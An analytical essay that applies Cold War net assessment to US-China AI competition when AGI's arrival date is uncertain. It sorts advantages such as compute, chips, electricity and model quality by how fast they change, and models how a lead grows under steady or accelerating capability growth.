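# Net assessment when the arrival date of AGI is uncertain

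## What net assessment does and why an uncertain AGI date tests it

Net assessment compares rival powers by examining both sides of a competition together. The analyst looks for lasting strengths, weaknesses and trends, and reports any problems or opportunities this reveals. The method took shape in the United States during the Cold War, mainly through the work of Andrew Marshall, an economist who spent more than twenty years at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advised the Air Force. He then joined the National Security Council staff, and in October 1973 he moved to the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (ONA), which he directed until 2015.

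For two decades, Marshall mainly studied the Soviet Union, a rival whose forces and economy changed slowly. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across most cognitive tasks, is different because nobody knows when it will arrive. The outcome of a competition between states may depend on that date.

### The four questions and the four parts

In *Net Assessment*, Bracken (2006) compares the "net" in the term to net profit. Just as a business subtracts costs from revenue, an assessor sets one side's actions against the other's. Large governments do not do this automatically, because military planners know their own forces, intelligence agencies know the opponent's, and each guards its information. In a case Bracken describes from the 1950s, Soviet Bison and Bear bombers had engines so unreliable that few could have reached the United States. Only a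 handful of intelligence officials knew this, and secrecy rules kept them from telling RAND's analysts. RAND's studies therefore overstated Soviet nuclear striking power, and their readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect an error.

Net assessment had no agreed definition when Marshall began. On 29 March 1973 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, ordered a group under Marshall to define the process, discuss suitable methods and set reporting procedures (Kissinger, 1973, *Program for National Net Assessment*).

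Marshall gave his own answer in a memorandum that *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) dates to 10 April 1973. He listed four questions: whether the United States has a problem, how large the problem is, whether it is growing or shrinking, and what is causing it. An analyst who answers all four has produced a diagnosis, in roughly the medical sense, and leaves the treatment to someone else.

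Kissinger's order for the first national assessment followed in September 1973 and had the same structure. In *National Net Assessment of the Comparative Costs and Capabilities* he asked for the status of the US-Soviet competition in maintaining military forces, the trends in it, the main areas of American advantage or disadvantage, and the problems and opportunities these implied. The list does not include a recommended policy or a number of years to look ahead.

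Skypek, who drew on declassified papers and interviews with current and former ONA staff, divides a finished assessment into four parts: trends, doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios. He illustrates them with two imaginary neighbors, Green and Orange. Green buys combat aircraft over ten years but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows quickly and it buys the munitions. An analyst who had followed Green's purchases over the long term would have understood how one more could upset the balance.

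Doctrine is how a country intends to use its forces. To assess it, the analyst would check whether Green's air force was moving from a defensive to an offensive posture. Marshall's favored example of why doctrine matters was the German defeat of France in 1940. The Allies had more forces overall, but the Germans had better ideas about how to use theirs.

An asymmetry is a difference that gives one competitor an advantage in some part of the competition. Green now leads in the air, while Orange remains stronger on land and at sea, and each will prepare for war with those differences in mind. Finally, scenarios extend the trends into several plausible futures, over a period that Skypek puts at twenty to twenty-five years. Analysts often explore them through wargames, in which a Red team plays the adversary, a Blue team plays the home side and a Control team referees. The games also guard against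 mirror-imaging, the mistake of assuming that an opponent reasons the way one's own side does.

### Three habits with different origins

Descriptions of net assessment tend to treat three separable habits as one. Its practitioners do not recommend actions, do not make point forecasts (predictions of a single date or value), and look decades ahead. The documents provide stronger evidence for some of these habits than for others.

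Marshall stated the first one as a principle in the 1973 memorandum, writing that assessors should aim at "diagnosis of problems and opportunities, rather than recommended actions". He called the focus on diagnosis especially significant, and William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, agreed. In practice, assessors have been a little less strict. Bracken writes that net assessment rarely recommends a particular strategy, since that is the policymaker's job, but does define features any good strategy should have.

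The second habit has weaker support in the early texts. In 1973 Marshall contrasted diagnosis with recommended action, not with prediction. The clearest statement that he distrusted prediction comes from a retrospective published shortly after his death. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019) reports his view that predictions were "a dangerous foundation for national security". That is probably a fair account of his temperament, but it does not mean that he did without estimates of the future.

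His RAND report of April 1972, *Long Term Competition with the Soviets*, shows this. According to its summary (available in German as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets*, 1972), Marshall wanted defense analysts to develop Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to uncertain events and revise them as evidence comes in. He complained that American planners spent so much on hedges against unlikely developments that they had too little left for likelier ones. That complaint requires some estimate of what is likely. According to Skypek, Marshall also reasoned in 1976 that as Soviet missiles became more accurate, American missiles in fixed silos would become more vulnerable and the American threat of retaliation less credible. This is a forecast that gives a direction and a mechanism but no year.

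Marshall avoided basing a plan on a single expected future, which is narrower than refusing to predict. Bracken defends making estimates, and even the third of the 1973 questions, whether a problem is getting worse or better, requires a judgment about the future once anyone acts on the answer.

Net assessment's long horizon developed through practice, and earlier assessments looked less far ahead. From 1953 a committee of the National Security Council, later known as the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, compared American and Soviet nuclear capabilities every year by working through imagined wars. Like net assessment, it examined both sides together, but it typically looked no more than two years ahead. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, had it abolished in the mid-1960s. Marshall later said its work had considerably influenced how senior officials saw the nuclear balance, so he evidently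 did not think a short horizon made such work worthless.

Andre's *Competitive Strategies* explains why Marshall's successors and colleagues settled on decades. A Pentagon planning program of 1986, which grew out of Marshall's ideas, sought to set enduring American strengths against enduring Soviet weaknesses. The planners thought through each proposal in at least three steps: an American move, a Soviet response and an American counter. They looked fifteen to twenty years ahead, or further, because enduring strengths and weaknesses are hard to change in less time than that. If the strengths that decide some other competition can change in three years, the same reasoning supports a much shorter horizon for it.

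### Choosing a time span

Bracken uses China's missile buildup to show what a long view can reveal. An analyst who asked every year whether China's leaders were about to attack Taiwan would have seen little change in Chinese forces from one year to the next. Yet China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan in the mid-1980s and more than 800 by the time Bracken wrote in 2006. That is an average of about forty a year, few enough to look like routine modernization. Many of the missiles could also reach well beyond Taiwan, which made them a concern for the whole of East Asia.

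The example shows that diagnosis can work without prediction. In 1996 an analyst could have said that a problem existed, that it was growing and what was causing it, without any view on whether or when China would attack. A full net assessment would also have had to cover Taiwan's defenses and American forces in the region, which a count of missiles leaves out. But the trend itself was informative because the build-up was gradual. Each year gave a fair idea of the next, and there was time to respond.

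Bracken advises officials to be "consciously thinking about the time span of the competition you are in". This can be read as advice to look decades ahead. He gives it under the heading of longer time spans, and contrasts it with following the news cycle or the change of administration every four or eight years, which usually set the pace of national security work in Washington. He thinks people who work to either schedule miss a great deal.

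However, the wording requires less than that. The assessor must decide how long the competition is, but the wording gives no figure. The preference for long spans corrects for the bias of large organizations, whose staff already attend to the short run. Andre supports the looser reading. "All advantages are transitory", he writes, and how long one lasts depends on the kind of advantage and on the opponent's willingness and ability to react. American planners were prepared to compete with the Soviet Union indefinitely, but within that competition they had to manage shorter timelines, for instance in artillery or air defense. This evidence suggests that the method requires assessors to choose a time span deliberately and justify it. Twenty years was a good choice for assessing Soviet forces and Chinese missiles.

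The choice is harder where change may be abrupt. Bracken recalls that the journalist John Gunther, after interviewing leaders in six countries in the summer of 1941, wrote that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. That had been true for nearly a century. Within months, Japanese victories showed that Britain ranked a distant third. Bracken uses the story to show that perceptions of power lag behind the facts. It also shows that the results of a slow shift can become visible all at once, when very little time is left to act.

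### The endless competition and its critics

In 1972 Marshall wrote that the strategic arms competition with the Soviet Union would be prolonged and "for planning purposes, endless", which let him set aside the question of how long it would last.

His argument relied heavily on this premise. Each side had limited resources in any period, so an American program that cost more than the Soviet response to it left the United States worse off for the next period. A planner who assumes that there will always be a next period judges a program by the position it leaves the country in. No investment has to pay off by a final date, so the planner doesn't need to estimate one. Marshall could ask in which technologies the United States should stay ahead, in which it could accept following, and how it could steer the competition into areas where the Soviets were weak. The answers did not depend on whether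 the rivalry lasted another fifteen years or fifty.

The premise was adopted "for planning purposes", so the dissolution of the Soviet Union in 1991, nineteen years after the report, does not refute it. Marshall treated the premise partly as something to check. RAND's summary of the 1972 report lists among the first tasks an assessment of the competition's main features, including whether the assumptions about it held. But the summary also calls for an argument that the long competition was inevitable and for efforts to persuade a wider public of this. Staff may be slow to test a premise that their office is promoting.

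Michael Desch, a political scientist, made a related criticism in a 2014 review of an admiring biography of Marshall by two former ONA staff members, Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts. The review, *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* in The National Interest, argues that Marshall had a "clear and consistent policy agenda" even though he admitted net assessment could offer neither clear predictions nor concrete advice. As Desch describes it, Marshall wanted the United States to prepare for a long rivalry with the Soviet Union and be ready to use military force to win it. Desch quotes the passage about an endless competition as evidence. He adds that Marshall consistently favored nuclear forces able to destroy Soviet weapons before they were launched, and that Marshall was wrong to believe the Soviets used their strategic resources more efficiently than the Americans did.

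Some of this is easy to answer. Marshall wrote the 1972 report at RAND, where advice was part of the job, and he set out the rule against recommendations a year later, for a different kind of product. Bracken's distinction also lets an assessor describe what a good strategy would need without choosing one.

A sympathetic reviewer in Strategic Studies Quarterly defends Marshall's record while conceding many of the disputed facts. The reviewer praises the accuracy of his predictions, reports his belief that Soviet collapse was inevitable, and credits him with the advice to "stay in the bomber business" because the Soviet Union would have to spend far more to defend its borders than the United States would spend on new bombers. If the praise is right, Marshall both predicted and advised, and did both well. Krepinevich and Watts worked at a research center that, according to Desch, reportedly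 received almost $3 million a year, about 40 percent of its budget, from ONA.

The more serious part of the charge is that an assessor who recommends nothing can still push policy in one direction by choosing what to treat as the problem. Skypek, citing Watts, reports that ONA's assessments of 1977 to 1979 strongly shaped official thinking about the nuclear balance. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, sent their findings to the White House, and they fed into Presidential Directive 59, which called for more limited nuclear options and the explicit targeting of Soviet leaders. Skypek notes that the change fitted Marshall's existing doubts about American nuclear doctrine. The assessments did not need to contain a recommendation to influence policy, so their assumptions deserved as much scrutiny as a recommendation would have received, although none of this shows that they were biased.

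Assuming a date for AGI, or choosing to leave the date out, would have the same kind of influence on an assessment of AI competition.

### What AGI changes

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and on state power are comparable to those of the industrial revolution. It is defined by its consequences, while AGI has already been defined by what it can do, so the two need not arrive together. A system that fell short of AGI might still transform an economy, and a country might have AGI for some years before its factories and armed forces made much use of it. A timeline is a person's or group's probabilities for when either will arrive, such as a 30 percent chance within five years and a 70 percent chance within twenty. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does much of the work of AI research. The largest gains might come within months in a fast takeoff, or take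 many years in a slow one.

If AGI or transformative AI could settle a competition or permanently change its terms, analysts can no longer assume an endless series of rounds. The importance of an advantage then depends on whether its owner still has it at the decisive time.

Skypek's two countries can show how an uncertain AGI date affects Marshall's questions. Suppose, for illustration, that Green's strength in AI starts at 100 and grows by 2 points a year, while Orange's starts at 60 and grows by 5. Orange gains 3 points a year on Green and catches up after a little more than thirteen years. Green is therefore ahead by 110 to 85 if AGI arrives in year 5, but Orange is ahead by 160 to 140 if it arrives in year 20.

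A diagnosis for Green can answer two of the four questions without an AGI arrival date. Green's position is getting worse every year, and the cause is Orange's faster growth. The answers to the other two questions, whether Green has a problem and how big it is, depend on whether AGI arrives in year 5 or year 20. But if capability rises slowly after AGI arrives (a slow takeoff), the date matters less, because Orange may still overtake Green after year 5. The first question for net assessment is therefore which parts of the diagnosis, if any, need a date.

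The second question is whether the method can keep pace with its subject. Marshall's staff first proposed a set of national assessments on 1 August 1972. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird objected, and Kissinger preferred to wait until after that year's presidential election. The effort had still not begun the following March, when Marshall suggested in a memorandum to Kissinger that they give it up unless it could start within a couple of months. The order for the first national assessment came on 1 September 1973, thirteen months after the proposal and before anyone had done the analysis. The delay probably did little harm, because the relative costs of the American and Soviet armed forces had barely changed in that time. In a competition over AI, the systems being compared could become obsolete in thirteen months.

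## Sorting national advantages in AI by how fast they change

In the example of Green and Orange, a single number stood for each country's strength in AI. An assessor comparing the United States and China has to separate that number into its components, because they change at different speeds. Administrative capacity, alliances and education usually take decades to change. Chip factories, electricity supply and data centers take years, while the quality of AI models and the algorithms behind them can change in months.

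Sorting an advantage requires knowing both how fast a country could change its position if it tried and how fast the gap between the two countries has actually moved. For example, AI models improve every few months, but the American lead over China in model quality has been measured in months for about three years.

### Administration, talent and alliances

The advantages that change most slowly are also the hardest to measure. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, from November 2026, Dan Wang describes the United States as a "lawyerly society" and China as an "engineering state", and argues that this difference shapes how each country governs and approaches AI. His description might answer Marshall's question about causes. But it provides no unit of measurement, so an analyst cannot use it to tell whether either side's advantage is growing.

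In a 2025 memo on AGI, part of its *Memos to the President*, the Special Competitive Studies Project counted at least two Chinese institutes that openly aimed to achieve AGI and no named national program in the United States. The organization, which wants the United States to win the competition, concluded that China was better organized to pursue AGI. Yet according to the same memo, a handful of large companies such as Google and OpenAI had produced most of the world's foundation models (large general-purpose models) over the previous five years. Counting programs seems to measure a government's intentions better than a country's capacity.

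A country's pool of AI talent can change faster than its education system. Training a generation of engineers takes decades, but trained engineers can emigrate. Wang reports that many Chinese researchers go to the United States for higher salaries and access to much more computing power. If the American lead in computing power disappeared, part of the lead in talent could disappear within a few years. The Special Competitive Studies Project thought that China might soon have more AI researchers and engineers than the United States.

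Alliances also take decades to build, but some analysts think they must produce results much sooner. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) treat AI infrastructure as a joint task for democracies, which they think have only a short time to pull ahead.

### Electricity, chips and data centers

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. In 2022 China generated about 8,950 terawatt-hours and the United States about 4,439, according to International Energy Agency figures in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo. This two-to-one ratio is for a single year, and measuring how fast it is changing would require data from several years.

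Total national electricity generation probably matters little over the next year or two. The research group Epoch AI estimates that AI compute draws tens of gigawatts worldwide. If it drew 30 gigawatts, it would use about 263 terawatt-hours a year, or 6 percent of American generation in 2022. But if demand then doubled every year, after three years it would equal nearly half of American generation and about a quarter of China's. China's larger supply would therefore matter more if AGI arrived in five years than if it arrived in one.

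The United States is far ahead in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI compute has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent in China. Epoch based its estimates mainly on customs records, since almost all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan. The American share of newly acquired compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report on the data, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but it relies more on weaker ones, partly because of export controls.

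Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* compares unlike chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. One Ascend 910B from the Chinese company Huawei counts as about 0.35 of an H100. Huawei's roughly 112,500 AI chips in the first quarter of 2024 were equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, while Nvidia sold about 550,000 H100s and H200s in that quarter. Epoch warns against taking the margins of error on the Huawei figures too literally, and it gives the same figures for each of the first three quarters of 2024. The figures therefore give a rough idea of Huawei's output that year but cannot show how fast it was changing.

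Other estimates of the American lead in compute range from about seven to one (Wang) to nine to one. Some uncertainty is unavoidable. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that companies can rent capacity remotely, so a data center's location does not determine who uses it. Smuggling also distorts trade records. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At Epoch's price of $25,000 for an H100, $3 billion would buy 120,000 chips, compared with the roughly 2.7 million H100s and H200s that Nvidia sold in 2024 alone. Smuggling through this one route could help a Chinese laboratory a good deal, but it would not erase a seven-to-one national lead.

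The world's total AI computing power is growing quickly. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, found that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

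This finding, from October 2026, concerns new sales. In January, Epoch had reported that total capacity was doubling every seven months, having grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The two figures measure different quantities over different periods, so they do not show that growth slowed between January and October. The capacity to run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, has grown faster than either new sales or total capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put that growth at 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute.

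These are all worldwide rates. If American and Chinese compute both grew 2.5-fold a year, the ratio between them would stay the same. But the ratio could change quickly, because at a steady 2.5-fold a year, the chips sold in the latest two years make up 84 percent of all the compute ever sold. If the United States and China each received 41 percent of new compute from now on, instead of 72 and 10 percent, the American advantage would fall from 7.2 to 1 to about 1.3 to 1 in two years. This is unlikely, since it would require an end to export controls and a huge Chinese building program. Still, the United States keeps its lead only while it goes on getting most of the new chips.

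Data centers can be built fast enough to change computing capacity greatly within a few years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has an estimated 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

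Chip manufacturing changes more slowly. Analysts cited in the Special Competitive Studies Project's memo estimate that China's government has pledged well over $100 billion to its semiconductor industry since the mid-2010s, at least double the American federal contribution. After about a decade, China still depends on weaker AI chips. The United States depends on Taiwan for packaging, and a war or blockade could quickly interrupt that supply. An advantage that takes years to build can therefore disappear much faster, so the assessor should record separately how fast it can be gained and how fast it can be lost.

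### Measuring the gap between models

Analysts usually measure the gap between two models by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) does this for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it.

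On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. When Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was 64 days. It then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. The measured gap will therefore be smaller just after the follower releases a model than just before its next release.

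Raschka compares open models with closed ones, not China with the United States. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, so China leads by about three months among open-weight models.

The 93-day figure also only approximates China's lag behind the United States. Simon Willison, a software developer, tried Kimi K3.1 Pro through Moonshot's service before the weights were public, so a comparison of countries would use an earlier date for Kimi. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores sooner with private models.

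Other measures of the gap between open and closed models give different results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports an average gap of about four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mozilla also estimated a gap of 4.4 months from the evaluator METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. At the rate of progress Mozilla found for closed models, a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can.

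The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Alexander Barry compared models on a version of Epoch's index that measures cyber skills. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Whether the gap is closing depends on the benchmark too. In June 2026, Dborin (*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, 2026) fitted a line to the gap on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that it would reach zero on 3 December. Across 18 benchmarks, however, Dborin found that the average gap had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Raschka's measurement for 3 December, on a related index, still shows a gap of three months. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* instead judges the models of each period by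 the tests that best represented the frontier at the time.

Direct estimates of the gap between the two countries also vary. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, who thought Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, had cut the gap to "something approaching a matter of weeks". Raschka's method puts Kimi K3 95 days behind when its weights came out.

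Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, cites a gap in scores instead of time. On the Arena leaderboard, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 2.7 percent in 2026, down from 17 percent in 2023. Converting this gap into months requires knowing how fast the leading scores were rising. An assessor could reasonably put the American lead at anywhere from a few weeks to nine months, and there is no clear evidence of a steady trend in its length.

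### From a gap to a military use

A gap in months does not show what either country could do with its models. In *Net Technical Assessment*, Schmid, Ohlandt and Cochran (2024) propose a procedure for the Pentagon in which the analyst describes the state of the art in a given technology, measures each country's standing relative to the other, and then assesses how armed forces could use the technology to achieve important objectives. The RAND researchers adapted the procedure from Marshall's work and want analysts to start from capabilities that countries have demonstrated, reason through scenarios, and account for the domestic bureaucracies and institutions involved.

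Cybersecurity shows why the last step matters. Closed models set the state of the art, and Barry's six to seven months estimates China's standing, at least in open-weight models. For the military use, suppose a planner worries about attacks on software for which users have not yet installed a published fix. Epoch's researchers tested this with GLM-5.3 in an offline experiment. The model studied fixes for the Firefox browser and built working attacks on six recent versions without human input, for about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

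A six-month lead gives little protection against this kind of attack, because the trailing model is already good enough. The lead might matter much more for an operation that only the best models can carry out. Its importance therefore depends on the military purpose, as well as on how well an armed force could put the technology to use.

### Which advantages matter most if AGI comes soon

One view is that short timelines make slow-changing advantages decisive. Neither country can rebuild its schools, alliances or power grid within two years, so whichever has the better ones now will still have them when AGI arrives. The opposite view is that fast-changing advantages are decisive because only they can still shift in that time. A theft of model weights, a copied model or a single discovery could cancel a lead just before it mattered.

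Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a strong case for the more durable advantages, though it concerns compute rather than schools or alliances. Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow its most advanced research for the sake of safety because its main advantage is a multiyear lead in compute, at about nine to one. Its research lead is only a few months, and China could erase much of it overnight through theft or copying.

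Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, and that this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable AI. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in compute because researchers cannot run every step in parallel. On these estimates, speed rises roughly with the square root of compute.

Compute also determines how much AI a country can put to work. If China has 1 unit of compute and the United States has 9, and each uses half a unit for research, China has 0.5 left and the United States has 8.5, or 17 times as much.

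However, the ratio is nine to one between countries and 3.5 to one between laboratories. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate, which would reduce the American advantage in any single project. Export controls might also fail, and the earlier arithmetic suggests the national ratio could then drop a long way within two years.

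Elbaum argues that advantages that change quickly need more protection. In distillation, developers train a weaker "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher", using only the teacher's outputs. Elbaum cites a 2023 Stanford experiment that achieved similar instruction-following ability for $600, compared with $82,000 to train Meta's Llama model. Elbaum considers distillation a major reason Chinese models have caught up, and concludes that controls on chip exports are not enough to preserve the American lead.

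This is good evidence that a lead in models is fragile, but not that it is decisive. Copying brings a follower closer to the leader but is unlikely, alone, to put the follower in front. If China copied the best American models, the two countries would have similar models but very different numbers of chips to run them on. The compute advantage would then matter more, as Parrack argues.

A new discovery is harder to dismiss, because one country could make it and keep it secret. No one has measured how often such discoveries occur, and the value of even a brief lead depends on how fast capability is growing at the time.

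The argument for slow advantages is also weaker than it seems, because an advantage may be certain to last until AGI arrives and still be of little use by then. If AGI is two years away, China's extra electricity helps only as far as China can get chips to use it, whereas over fifteen years China might develop a chip industry to match. American data centers are already running. Short timelines therefore favor the country that has more working chips and better models today, however fast those advantages change, while long timelines favor the country with more of the resources needed to build them. An assessor can list and sort the advantages without an arrival date, but needs at least a rough range of dates to decide how much weight each one deserves.

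Analysts can use construction times and sales growth to make fairly firm estimates of how soon either country could change the balance in compute, but for administration, alliances and education they have to rely on judgment.

| Advantage | Who leads now | Change so far | Alterable in 2 years? | In 5 years? | In 15 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative capacity | Disputed | No measured rate | No | Slightly | Yes |
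| Alliances | United States | No measured rate | Easier to lose than to gain | Partly | Yes |
| Education and talent | United States attracts more top researchers | China gaining in numbers, rate unknown | Only through migration | Partly | Yes |
| Electricity | China, about 2 to 1 in 2022 | Figures for one year only | Little | Partly | Yes |
| Chip manufacturing | United States and its partners, especially Taiwan | China still behind after about a decade of heavy spending | Only through disruption | Partly | Yes |
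| Compute and data centers | United States, about 7 or 9 to 1 | US share of new compute 72% since 2022, 78% in early 2026 | Yes, if access to chips changes | Yes | Yes |
| Models and algorithms | United States, by weeks to nine months | No clear trend; average lead of seven months from 2023 to January 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

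## What a lead is worth when capability growth speeds up

To judge whether an American lead of a few weeks or nine months matters, an assessor has to estimate how large a capability gap it represents. The faster capability is growing, the larger the gap, so a lead that is trivial when growth is slow can be decisive when growth is fast.

### Steady doubling

Suppose capability doubles every D months and the follower moves along the same path as the leader, L months behind. The leader is then L/D doublings ahead, so its capability is 2^(L/D) times the follower's. For a three-month lead, this ratio is about 1.26 if capability doubles every nine months, 2 if every three months, and 8 if every month.

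The formula only works for a quantity that can sensibly double, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Most benchmark scores don't qualify, because a model that scores 160 on an index is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 80. Mozilla estimates that a 4.4-month lead allows tasks about 1.7 times as long, which implies a doubling time of just under six months. At that rate, a three-month lead allows tasks about 1.4 times as long.

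Faster growth also magnifies any error in measuring the lead. The table gives the capability ratio for leads across roughly the range of current estimates.

| Doubling time | Lead of 2 weeks | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.04 | 1.26 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.12 | 2 | 8 |
| 1 month | 1.41 | 8 | 512 |

The assessor can tolerate not knowing which column is right if capability doubles every nine months, but not if it doubles every month, because the whole assessment then depends on which column is right.

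A high ratio does not guarantee a large advantage, because the trailing model may already be good enough for the task, as it was in the Firefox experiment.

### Growth that feeds on itself

AI that speeds up AI research could shorten the doubling time. In the simplest case, the percentage growth rate is proportional to capability, so doubling capability doubles the rate. If C is capability and k is a constant, then dC/dt = kC². The solution is C = 1/(k(T − t)), where T − t is the number of months left before capability would become infinite under this formula.

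When the leader is t months from the limit, a follower L months behind on the same path is t + L months from it, so the leader's capability is (t + L)/t times the follower's. With a three-month lead, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as the follower at 12 months from the limit, twice as capable at three months and seven times as capable at half a month.

The first of these figures is almost the same as the 1.26 for steady doubling every nine months, so an assessor who measured only the ratio between the two countries could not tell which kind of growth was under way. Nine months later, the ratio would still be 1.26 on the steady path but 2 on the accelerating one. Two and a half months after that, the ratio on the accelerating path would be 7, although the lead had been three months throughout.

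Real growth would hit limits before then, because chips, electricity and time for experiments are finite. How soon it hit them would determine whether the ratio ever reached 7. If both countries eventually reached the same ceiling, the follower would get there three months after the leader and close the gap, so the leader's large advantage would last only a few months.

Both formulas assume that the follower repeats the leader's progress at the same pace. But Parrack estimates that more compute might make an American laboratory's research 1.9 times as fast, which suggests that the follower could be slower. If two laboratories have equal AI today and the faster one is 12 months from the limit, the slower one needs 1.9 times as long, or about 23 months. A lead of zero therefore grows to almost 11 months. Theft or copying would reduce the lead.

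### Three models of takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published an influential model of takeoff speed. It measures AI progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms using it. Takeoff begins when AI can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks and ends when it can do all of them. Davidson estimates how much more effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks than to do 20 percent of them, then calculates how quickly spending, better chips and better software would supply it. AI speeds up this growth as it takes over more of the research.

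The gap between the two stages is hard to estimate because nobody has crossed it yet. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, takeoff would last four years for a gap of a factor of 10,000 and two years for a factor of 100, before counting any feedback from AI.

Researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, consider a narrower possibility called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms so fast that capability soars without any more chips. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that the outcome in many models of this depends on a parameter called r. Analysts commonly estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of the inputs to AI research. If r is above 1, feedback outweighs diminishing returns, and Davidson's chart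 of the model shows software improving explosively within five to eight months of full automation. If r is below 1, progress peters out.

A simple model shows why the threshold is r = 1. If efficiency rises as the r-th power of all the research done so far, doubling efficiency requires multiplying total research by 2^(1/r). Once AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency also doubles the research done each month. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 times as long as the one before. When r is 2, each takes 0.71 times as long as the last; when r is 1, each takes the same time; and when r is 0.5, each takes twice as long.

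Suppose the first doubling takes six months. With r at 2, a three-month lead gives the leader algorithms 1.46 times as efficient as the follower's after one doubling, and twice as efficient after three. With r at 0.5, the advantage is 1.33 times after one doubling but only 1.07 times after three. The lead becomes more valuable in the first case and loses most of its value in the second. (The formula in the previous part assumed no diminishing returns at all.)

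Estimates of r are uncertain because nobody outside the laboratories knows how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing. Davidson mentions rumors of tenfold gains a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, found much slower progress in public methods. They trained small models on combinations of published designs and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, tenfold annual growth is about 3.6 times as fast as 1.9-fold growth. With the same growth in research inputs, the two rates would give estimates of r that differ by the same factor, which is easily enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold.

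Part of the difference may come from the size of the models. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 computing operations per training run, and many new algorithms help more in larger runs. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25.

Estimates of r may also be too high. In recent years companies have used new algorithms in ever larger training runs, which increased the measured gains. During a software explosion, compute would stay roughly constant and the gains would be smaller. Davidson accepts that analysts should lower their estimates of r, but thinks the correction is small, because companies probably measure progress every few months and training runs grow little in that time.

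Davidson's invented figures for a full-year comparison show how much could depend on holding compute constant. A company measures a gain of about 3.3-fold, but would have found only 2.5-fold with constant compute. That lowers the growth rate by about a quarter, enough to reduce r from 1.2, which implies an explosion, to 0.9, which implies that progress fizzles out. He wants AI companies to publish the data needed to make the real calculation.

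The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has a model in which AI first automates coding and then research taste, meaning skill in choosing experiments and interpreting their results. The final stage is an intelligence explosion, whose speed depends largely on how quickly research taste improves and how fast new ideas become harder to find. Thomas Kwa, whose work appears in METR's *Notes* (2026), built a simpler version of this model with eight parameters.

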